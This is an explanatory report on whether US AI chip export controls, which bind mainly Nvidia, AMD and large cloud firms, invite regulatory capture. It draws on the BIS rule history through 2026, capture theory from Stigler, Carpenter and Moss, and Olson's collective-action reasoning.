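# Regulatory capture risk when AI compute rules bind only a few firms

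## What are the AI compute rules, and whom do they bind?

AI compute rules are government rules on who may buy, sell, export or rent the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The most developed set is American and consists mainly of export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Since 2022 their main purpose has been to keep the best chips away from China. They formally apply to anyone who ships a covered chip, but they fall mostly on a handful of companies: Nvidia, its smaller rival AMD, and the largest cloud firms, which own data centers and rent out the computing power.

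Rules this narrow raise an old worry about regulatory capture, in which a special interest, usually the regulated industry, steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Judging whether this is likely with AI chips requires knowing how the chips reach their users and at which points the government can block them.

### From chip designer to user

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games. The others are custom designs for AI work, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

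Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers using a huge body of text and images. Several US rules have begun to treat a model as one of the largest once its training run reaches 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, though in practice developers get perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and about 29,000 of them would need 100 days. Because the chips have to swap results constantly, the speed of the links between them and of the memory beside each one matters almost as much as the speed of the chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has at various times set limits on all three.

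Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips using machines from suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands. Fast memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and TSMC or a packaging contractor joins the memory and processor into one unit. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn build the units into racks. A cloud firm installs the racks in a data center, and an AI developer, a bank or a university rents time on them over the internet. The hardware can cross a border at almost any of these steps, but renting time on it requires no shipment.

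### How an export license works

The legal basis for the rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keep a list of controlled items and require a license to export them. It also frees BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments before issuing the final one. BIS used that freedom in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China that took effect the day it was published. Outsiders may therefore first see a rule when it is already law, after any companies BIS consulted have given their views.

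BIS's main measure for deciding which chips to cover is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. BIS classifies chips above the thresholds under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090.

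Chipmakers can also design products to stay under a published threshold. The 2022 controls covered chips with fast links, so Nvidia cut the link speed of its China models from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling them, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. BIS closed that gap a year later, and Nvidia then brought out the H20, with a TPP just under 2,400. BIS can also tell a particular company that a particular product now needs a license, as it did to Nvidia with the H20 in April 2025.

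A company applying to BIS for a license states what it is shipping, how much, to whom and for what use. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review the application alongside Commerce. If they disagree, the case moves up through interagency committees and can reach the president.

Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it, while under case-by-case review they have no default and weigh each sale on its facts. Both policies leave the license requirement in place. In January 2026 BIS moved one class of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, testing and the buyer's security. The class covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about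 20,900, just under the limit, which makes this general rule close to a rule about that one product. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from the change, reasoning that companies apply more readily when refusal is not the default.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls apply even to chips made abroad, such as in Taiwan, if the factory used American technology, software or equipment to make them. Renting was the large exception, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country. BIS had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

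BIS narrowed that exception on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A company seeking to influence AI compute rules may therefore have more success lobbying those two bodies than lobbying BIS.

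### How few firms there are

Nvidia held about 70 percent of the AI chip market in the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The article also reports forecasts that servers with custom chips, mostly designed in-house by cloud firms, will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026, and that custom chip shipments will grow by 44.6 percent over the year, against 16.1 percent for GPUs sold on the open market. The two shares measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate AMD's share, but AMD is a distant second to Nvidia among companies that sell GPUs on the open market. Chips designed by four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and China's Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI.

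Ownership is about as concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that Google held the most, mainly in its own TPUs. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by then. A researcher at Epoch AI guessed that the best-known independent developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together owned or rented the equivalent of fewer than 4 million.

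These estimates come from company accounts, press reports and analysts, and Epoch AI's sales figures are typically accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. No plausible error would mean that the industry has many firms. The growth of in-house chips adds few companies to the list, because those taking share from Nvidia are largely the cloud firms that already own most of the computing power.

The ownership figure overstates the reach of the rules in one respect, because it covers the whole world, including the United States. Export controls do not apply to a chip that Microsoft buys in the United States and installs in Iowa. A large share of the computing power these five firms own never needs an export license.

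### Which firms must comply, and which only feel the effects

A bound firm is a company that must itself comply with a rule. Nvidia and AMD are the clearest examples, because they cannot sell covered chips abroad without a license. A server maker or distributor that ships a covered chip abroad also needs a license, whoever designed the chip. Chip factories and packaging firms are bound too, because they must presume that certain advanced chips are covered unless the customer is a designer that BIS has cleared or they can show that the chips are not covered. The November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show this.

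The rules bind cloud firms that equip data centers abroad, but not all on the same terms. The November rule requires a license to ship covered chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited buyers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. A qualifying American cloud firm building in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The difference can be defended on security grounds, because BIS can more easily inspect and punish an American parent, but it also gives American firms a commercial advantage.

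Some duties bind a company only through another company's license. A Chinese buyer of H200s must screen its own customers, and the American exporter certifies to BIS that the buyer does so.

Many other companies have a lot at stake in the rules but don't file license applications. An American start-up that rents GPUs pays more if chips are scarce, and may gain if fewer go abroad. A Chinese AI laboratory loses access to hardware without being party to an application. This matters for capture because a firm with pending license applications has a standing reason to talk to BIS, and BIS has a reason to listen, while a start-up has to find another way to reach the agency.

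The rules bind more firms than they did a year ago. Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, and many of the newly affected operators are foreign and much smaller than Amazon or Google. A few firms still design the chips and own most of them, but "only a few firms" is becoming a less accurate description of everyone who must comply.

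### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the tools to make them, to China.
- **November 17, 2023:** Tighter thresholds take effect, in a package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarized as closing loopholes.
- **December 2024:** BIS extends the China controls to high-bandwidth memory.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries.
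- **April 2025:** BIS tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell the H20 in China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves China sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15 percent of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- **November 2025:** BIS pauses a rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).
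- **December 8, 2025:** President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, a date that BIS gives in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- **January 15, 2026:** Case-by-case review begins for the H200 and similar chips.
- **May 31, 2026:** BIS issues guidance that chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China still need a license, a duty that Holland & Knight (2026) traces to 2023.
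- **July 14, 2026:** BIS publishes a rule easing exports to the United Arab Emirates.
- **July 2026:** Senator Jim Banks gets his AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to restrict chip sales to China, into the Senate defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026); Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports a move to include three such measures.
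- **November 12, 2026:** Nvidia announces the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting chips, as Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*.
- **November 19, 2026:** The remote access rule takes effect and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
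- **November 30, 2026:** Nvidia, with Huang newly reinstated, expands its own export control program, as Dille (2026) reports in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*.
- **December 3, 2026:** Senate Banking chair Tim Scott backs adding chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026); Huang testifies in the Senate the same day, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

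Over four years, US policy on the H20 and H200 has centered on what officials would let one company, Nvidia, sell. An agency that deals with so few large firms can learn each one's business in detail, and it knows whom to call when chips go missing. But BIS has to ask Nvidia for some information about its chips and customers, and the government has tied some of its own aims, and for a time a claim on revenue, to Nvidia's sales. Does a short list of bound firms make the regulator's work easier, or does it leave the regulator dependent on the companies it is supposed to control?

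## What counts as regulatory capture?

A regulator can depend on a company for information without being captured by it. BIS may need Nvidia's engineers to explain a chip and still refuse to let Nvidia sell it. People also tend to call any rule that suits a company they dislike "capture", so a useful definition has to be strict enough to exclude some cases.

### Stigler and the purchase of regulation

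Most accounts of regulatory capture begin with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. The idea has been associated with him ever since, although the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

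In Stigler's account, a political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. Voters rarely resist the favors an industry gets in return, because each voter loses only a little from any one favor and has little reason to study it. An industry can ask for cash, price-fixing or measures against substitute products, but Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek limits on new competitors. American quotas on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited the industry just as much. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new entrant, so they preferred the quotas.

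Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The data fitted his predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence than these statistics, because concern for the road surface can't explain them. Both states allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

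Even so, the pattern shows only who gained, and Stigler was too quick to infer lawmakers' intentions from it. The economist Roger Noll objected that all regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Stigler accepted that governments sometimes force regulation on an industry, as with heavy taxes on whiskey, but he thought such cases were exceptional. AI compute rules began as one of these exceptions. The US government imposed the 2022 export controls for national security, and Nvidia responded by redesigning its chips to fall outside them, which suggests it had not sought the rules.

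### A stricter definition

In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the research that followed Stigler, Dal Bó defined capture broadly as the process through which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). By that definition, nearly all successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying that improves a rule.

Dal Bó's review also covers a more exact model, in the tradition of the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, the legislature doesn't, and the agency sometimes finds out. If the agency reports what it has learned, the legislature can set tougher terms. If the agency keeps quiet, the firm keeps the extra profit and can use part of it to reward the agency. The firm has a reason to do this only because the agency knows things the legislature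 doesn't. BIS is in a similar position, since it learns a good deal from license applications that the public never sees.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offered a narrower definition. For them, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. (Other interests, such as a labor union, can do the same.) They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

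- give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for critics to prove it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence its regulator does not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it only records what one interested man predicted. They think the best-documented American case is probably the Civil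 Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not let in a single new major airline since 1938. Even in that case, they find that proof that the airlines caused the policy is hard to come by.

This standard will miss some real cases. Companies seldom leave a record of asking an official to harm the public, and an executive may sincerely believe that the company's interest and the country's are the same. Carpenter and Moss accept these misses because they think false diagnoses of capture are more common than missed ones. Companies and officials do much of their talking about chip controls in private, so a failure to show capture does not establish that there was none.

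Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the rule's benefits, but the rule still does more good than harm. The distinction depends on the rule's effect on the public, not on how eager officials were to please the industry. A chip rule with an indefensible exception for one product would count as weak capture if it still kept most of the best chips from the buyers it was meant to exclude.

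### Capture that weakens a rule

Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss describe another kind, corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule's wording, application or enforcement weakened. They point to two federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. They argue that most recent alarm about capture has concerned this kind of weakening. They also think companies find it easier to unite behind looser rules, which save all of them money, than behind a barrier that helps some and hurts others.

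Compute rules mostly create a risk of corrosive capture. An export control takes customers away from a chip company without stopping an American start-up from designing a competing chip. When BIS refuses Nvidia a license for China, Huawei probably benefits because it has less competition at home. Nvidia therefore gains from a higher threshold, a more generous license policy or lax enforcement. A single number can matter a great deal, as when the January 2026 limit only just let in AMD's MI325X. That could be the result of capture, or officials could have decided for their own reasons which chips to allow and then set the limit to fit them.

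Stigler's kind of capture is also possible, mainly by cloud firms. The license exemption that qualifying American cloud firms received in November 2026 would be an example only if those firms sought it for their own advantage and the security argument for it is weak.

The distinction also affects what to do about a badly captured rule. Stigler's followers usually recommended abolishing it. If the capture was corrosive, abolition would complete the weakening that the firms began, so Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the rule.

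### How firms influence regulators

Lobbying is the most visible channel. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) cites figures showing that the number of US lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. Companies that lobby often make political donations too. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Donations can affect BIS, even though its staff are unelected, because the president and members of Congress oversee them. A company can also threaten an agency with lawsuits or political trouble, and even an agency that wants to serve the public may back down.

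A company can also control technical information. Officials who know they lack expertise seek it from people who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* notes that in AI those people tend to work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. A company may withhold facts. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A company may also shift the debate to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating the armed forces about their own statistics, a debate that outsiders nearly always lose. Another interviewee described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing power threshold at which the law treats a model as advanced. Chip controls use many such thresholds, and a chip's designer is the first to know how fast it will run and how easily engineers could slow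 it down to stay under a limit.

People move between agencies and companies in both directions. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and one who has taken such a job brings contacts and knowledge of how decisions get made. One interviewee mentioned Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide, who had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but a company of its size might have got it anyway. Lists of names, such as *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, call for the same caution, because it is much harder to document what someone did for a new employer, and whether it worked, than to document the job change.

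The least visible channel is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials more readily accept the views of people they know socially, admire or see as part of their own group, without being offered anything in return. One interviewee thought that some politicians echo technology executives to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Others said that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. That race is also the official reason for the chip controls, so it can be used to argue for or against them. An official who has come to see Nvidia's foreign sales as a measure of American strength could loosen a control and sincerely believe that this served the control's purpose. Carpenter and Moss would call that capture only if the change harmed the public and the companies had deliberately spread the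 belief for their own benefit.

### What AI policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans from think tanks, universities, advocacy groups and Congress. The lead author showed each interviewee a table of possible channels and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
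| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, events) | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence through researchers who rely on industry) | 10 |
| Information management (withholding facts or releasing them selectively) | 9 |
| Status (deference to executives and technical experts) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
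| Procedural obstruction (deliberate delay) | 1 |
| Information overload (swamping officials with material) | 1 |

The experts put much less emphasis on money than on the framing of the debate. They disagreed about the movement of staff, which some said was already pervasive in Congress and others did not yet see as a major problem. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the use of rules against competitors. These answers fit the corrosive pattern better than Stigler's. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

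The counts show what informed outsiders considered important, but they don't show what changed a policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, so they left out the people best placed to describe the lobbying from the inside. The interviews were also about rules for AI models, at a time when the United States was enforcing none. BIS had by then been licensing chips for more than a year, and each application gave a company something specific to argue for. The ranking could easily be different for chips, with direct contact about particular products higher and academic research lower.

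*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or strained interpretation of existing laws. The articles are a broader source than 17 interviews, but they depend on what reporters noticed, and a news report of a tactic doesn't establish that the tactic worked.

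### Other reasons why a rule might favor a company

The company may have been right. Wei and colleagues stress that regulators need some help from industry, particularly in a technical field, and that influence which improves a policy is not capture. In practice, companies often mix good advice with self-interest. A former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on cybercrime. They offered useful expertise along with points that suited their employer. One check is whether people with nothing to gain made the same argument.

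Elections also change policy. President Trump took office five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, and a new administration may drop its predecessor's rules without any prompting from companies. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to be capture when elected politicians do it than when an agency does, because voters can punish the politicians. Capture is still possible, though, because the companies may have helped to pay for the campaign.

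Foreign governments can also press for a rule change. In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms as part of a trade truce in which China suspended some of its own controls on rare earth metals. Many American exporters were pleased, but China's power over the supply of those metals explains the decision well enough without assuming that exporters influenced it.

In the remaining possibility, rent extraction, the official pressures the firm, using a threatened or existing rule to obtain money or favors. A rent is profit above what a competitive market would allow. McChesney (1987), in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation*, and later in a book, *Money for Nothing*, argued that politicians can sell favors to industries that ask for them, but can also threaten to impose costs on a profitable company and then accept payment, usually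 in political contributions, for leaving it alone. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he meant the idea to supplement Stigler's theory, not replace it.

Whether a company pays depends on the cost of refusing. Suppose a threatened rule would cost it $1 billion and has a 40 percent chance of surviving in court, and a lawsuit would cost $50 million. If the official is certain to carry out the threat, refusing costs the company $450 million on average, so it does better to pay any smaller sum. Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, thought McChesney had underrated the option of refusing and suing. His example was a group of local telephone companies that had persuaded an appeals court to throw out federal rules on their prices, though the Supreme Court restored the regulator's authority the following year. Chip companies have less protection from the courts,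 because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review.

McChesney's main test concerned drug companies, whose shares fell while President Clinton was proposing to control medicine prices. The shares had not recovered even after the plan died and the Republicans won the 1994 elections. McChesney concluded that the companies had paid to remove the threat. The result is consistent with that, but investors may also have expected another attempt at price controls or seen other reasons for lower profits.

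Capture and rent extraction can produce the same final rule. Capture leaves a company better off than if officials had served the public, while rent extraction leaves it worse off than if the official it pays off had never made the threat. In April 2025 BIS required a license for H20 sales, and in August it permitted sales in return for a share of the proceeds. This looks like rent extraction, although the money was to go to the government and not, as in McChesney's examples, to a politician's campaign. It might equally be payment for a favor that Nvidia had lobbied for, and both could be true.

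### Four questions to ask of a rule change

Carpenter and Moss's standard, with these rival explanations added, comes down to four questions about any change to a compute rule.

1. **What did the firm ask for?** Lobbying disclosures, comment letters and testimony can answer this, provided that the request was specific and came before the change. A general wish for lighter regulation would match almost any outcome that a company likes.
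2. **Did the rule move that way?** The text of a rule is only part of the answer, since officials can also loosen a control through the licenses they grant and the violations they overlook. It matters too whether the firm got everything it wanted or a small part of it.
3. **What shows that the firm caused the move?** A meeting shortly before a decision is weak evidence, because large companies meet officials all the time. Wording that passes from a company's proposal into the rule is better, as is an official's own account of a change of mind. The case gets stronger still if no election, foreign government or disinterested expert was pushing the same way.
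4. **Did the change harm the rule's stated purpose?** For most chip controls, this means asking whether China obtained more advanced computing power than it would have under the old rule. The stated purpose is a stand-in for the public interest, on which people disagree, and officials who loosen a rule sometimes restate its purpose at the same time. The fairest comparison is with the purpose they gave when they first made the rule, together with any reasons they gave for changing it.

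## Why might a small number of firms help or hinder the regulator?

Those four questions apply once a rule has changed. Researchers have also tried to work out in advance what a regulator should expect when an industry has a small number of firms, and they disagree. People who study AI policy have mostly seen the short list of chip companies as an opportunity for governments, while economists who study lobbying have mostly seen industries with few firms as a danger.

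### The case for easier oversight

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the hopeful case at length. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few companies make and own most of the chips that can train the largest AI models.
2. Newcomers cannot replace those companies quickly.
3. A government that binds those companies can therefore find, count and withhold most of the computing power that matters.

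Chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms and data. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies. The United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

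A concentrated supply chain makes the regulator's job easier. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. For several steps in the supply chain, a company that dislikes an American rule has no other supplier to buy from.

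A regulator that oversees few companies also has few places to inspect. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide in 2023 were as large as the kind Microsoft used to train GPT-4. A rule can also leave almost everyone else unaffected, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set one of its thresholds at 10^26 operations. Renting enough computing power for a training run of that size cost at least $100 million at the time, more than university laboratories and most start-ups could afford.

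Having only a few firms also makes responsibility clearer. If a dangerous model is running on rented chips, officials can ask the cloud firm to shut it down and identify the customer, much as police go to the company hosting an illegal website. In a market with hundreds of small resellers, each can blame the one before it. Unlike a trader who makes one shipment and closes down, a company that will file dozens of license applications next year has a reason to answer truthfully this year, because the officials who catch it lying will also review those applications.

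The argument is weakest on how long it will stay true. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off Chinese buyers gives them a stronger motive to build a supply chain without American companies, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for any given level of ability. But they argue that the day's most capable models will still need enormous numbers of chips, so a government can at least keep track of the leaders.

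A more important problem for capture is that the government has to ask cloud firms what their customers are doing, because a data center's location reveals little about this. Sastry and colleagues want know-your-customer requirements, which oblige companies to identify customers before selling them chips or renting them computing power. They warn that cloud firms profit from letting too many customers in, and would have the government set the terms while the firms supply the technical means. One of their more speculative ideas is a chip that stops working unless a regulator renews its license, with the chip's producer running the system. Each proposal gives a firm a role in enforcing the rule that binds it. Sastry and colleagues recognize that companies may attempt regulatory capture in response to greater government control over computing power. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, one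 of the largest users of computing power.

### Why one large firm will pay when a hundred small ones will not

The argument that few firms make the regulator dependent has different premises:

1. A company pays for political influence when its own share of the gain is larger than the cost, and a large company is more likely to be in that position.
2. The agency learns things that the company would like to keep from the legislature, and the company can reward it for keeping quiet.
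3. The government needs what the company makes, so the company need not take the heaviest penalties seriously.

The reasoning behind the point about influence comes from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, which argued that a group with a common interest may not act on it, as people had tended to assume it would. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a short restatement of the theory, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. If the tariff passes, it benefits farmers whether or not they paid dues to the lobbying group, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money, and if all the farmers reason this way, there is no campaign.

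The same reasoning gives a different answer when one member of the group is very large. Suppose a rule costs an industry $10 billion, and a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of repeal by two percentage points. The campaign is worth $200 million to the industry on average (2 percent of $10 billion). A company that bears 80 percent of the rule's cost can expect to gain $160 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself and expect to come out $110 million ahead. If 100 companies share the rule's cost equally, each can expect to gain only $2 million, and none would spend $50 million to get it.

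Olson's condition for a company to act alone is that its share of the industry's gain exceeds the campaign's cost divided by the total gain. Here the threshold is a $50 million cost divided by a $200 million gain, or 25 percent.

| Who bears the cost of the rule | Expected gain to the largest firm | Will it pay for the campaign alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One firm bears 80 percent | $160 million | Yes |
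| Four equal firms | $50 million | It breaks even |
| Five equal firms | $40 million | No, but two could profitably share the cost |
| 100 equal firms | $2 million | No |

Five equal firms are the hardest case to predict. Any two of them would together gain $80 million from a $50 million campaign, so a pair has reason to go ahead even if the other three contribute nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this situation in general terms and notes that the pair can't punish the others by giving up without hurting themselves. Each firm may therefore wait for another to begin. Olson thought that so few firms would notice one another's behavior and could, given time, negotiate a joint campaign.

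The theory also applies to how much a company spends once it decides to act. The firm bearing 80 percent of the cost stops when another dollar of lobbying would bring the industry less than $1.25, because its own share would be less than a dollar. A firm bearing 1 percent would stop when another dollar would bring the industry less than $100. Smaller firms get the result for free, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small". If Nvidia pays for a campaign against a limit that also affects AMD, AMD benefits without spending anything.

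This argument depends on the campaign raising the chance of repeal by two percentage points, an effect nobody can measure. If the increase were only half a point, the company with 80 percent would expect to gain $40 million and would not campaign. Market share is also a poor guide to who bears a rule's cost, since export controls don't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson found that the lasting ones offer "selective incentives", benefits that only members receive. American farm organizations recruited through cooperatives and insurance companies, and doctors' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. An industry with a hundred firms can therefore still capture its regulator, but it has to organize its members first, which a dominant firm does not. Potential entrants to an industry almost never have such incentives to offer one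 another. Start-ups that rent chips similarly share an interest in the rules but have few such incentives to keep them organized.

### Lobbying alone or together

Bombardini and Trebbi (2012), in *Competition and Political Organization*, found that competitive industries are the most likely to lobby through a trade association. Firms in concentrated industries, and those whose products have no close substitutes, more often lobby by themselves. Olson's theory might instead suggest that competitive industries, with many small firms, would hardly lobby as a group at all.

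They used the reports that American lobbyists must file on who pays them, how much and for which issues. From the reports for 1999 to 2001, they worked out how much of each industry's spending on trade policy came from individual companies and how much from associations. Most industries did nearly all of it one way or the other. In roughly 40 to 55 percent of them, depending on the sample, individual companies accounted for more than 90 percent of the spending. In another 15 to 20 percent, associations did. Industries whose products were hard to substitute had an individual share about four to six percentage points higher than the rest. (The difference was 18 to 28 points in the underlying tendency that their statistical model estimates, which ignores the fact that a share can't go below zero or above 100 percent.)

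Bombardini and Trebbi's explanation is about prices. A company making an unusual product gains a lot from a tariff on the foreign version because its customers have no alternative. If customers could easily switch to another American product, a tariff protecting only one of them would achieve little, and the companies do better by asking for a tariff on everything. Bombardini and Trebbi also report, from an earlier version of their work, that industries lobbying mainly through associations obtained more protection than those whose firms lobbied separately. They leave the reason open, but the finding counts against the assumption that a giant firm acting alone must be the most effective lobbyist.

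Part of this reasoning reverses for export licenses. Suppose BIS allows Nvidia to sell a chip in China but refuses AMD. The more similar the two companies' chips are, the more business Nvidia gains from AMD's absence, and the more attractive a private deal becomes. The tariff study is therefore a poor guide to lobbying over a license for one product. It is probably a better guide to lobbying over a rule that the government must keep or drop for everyone, such as the AI Diffusion Rule, because no company can get a private deal on it. Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence that companies mostly lobby together on general laws.

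### What the agency can hide

Olson explains who will pay for influence, but not what an agency can offer in return. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, proposed that it can offer to keep a firm's secret from the legislature. Their model, introduced in the previous section, shows how much that secret is worth and what the legislature should do about it.

Congress pays a company to produce something. The company's technology is either cheap or expensive to run, and only the company knows which. If Congress pays enough to cover the expensive technology, a company with the cheap one can claim to have the expensive one and keep the difference. Economists call this difference an information rent, and R stands for its size.

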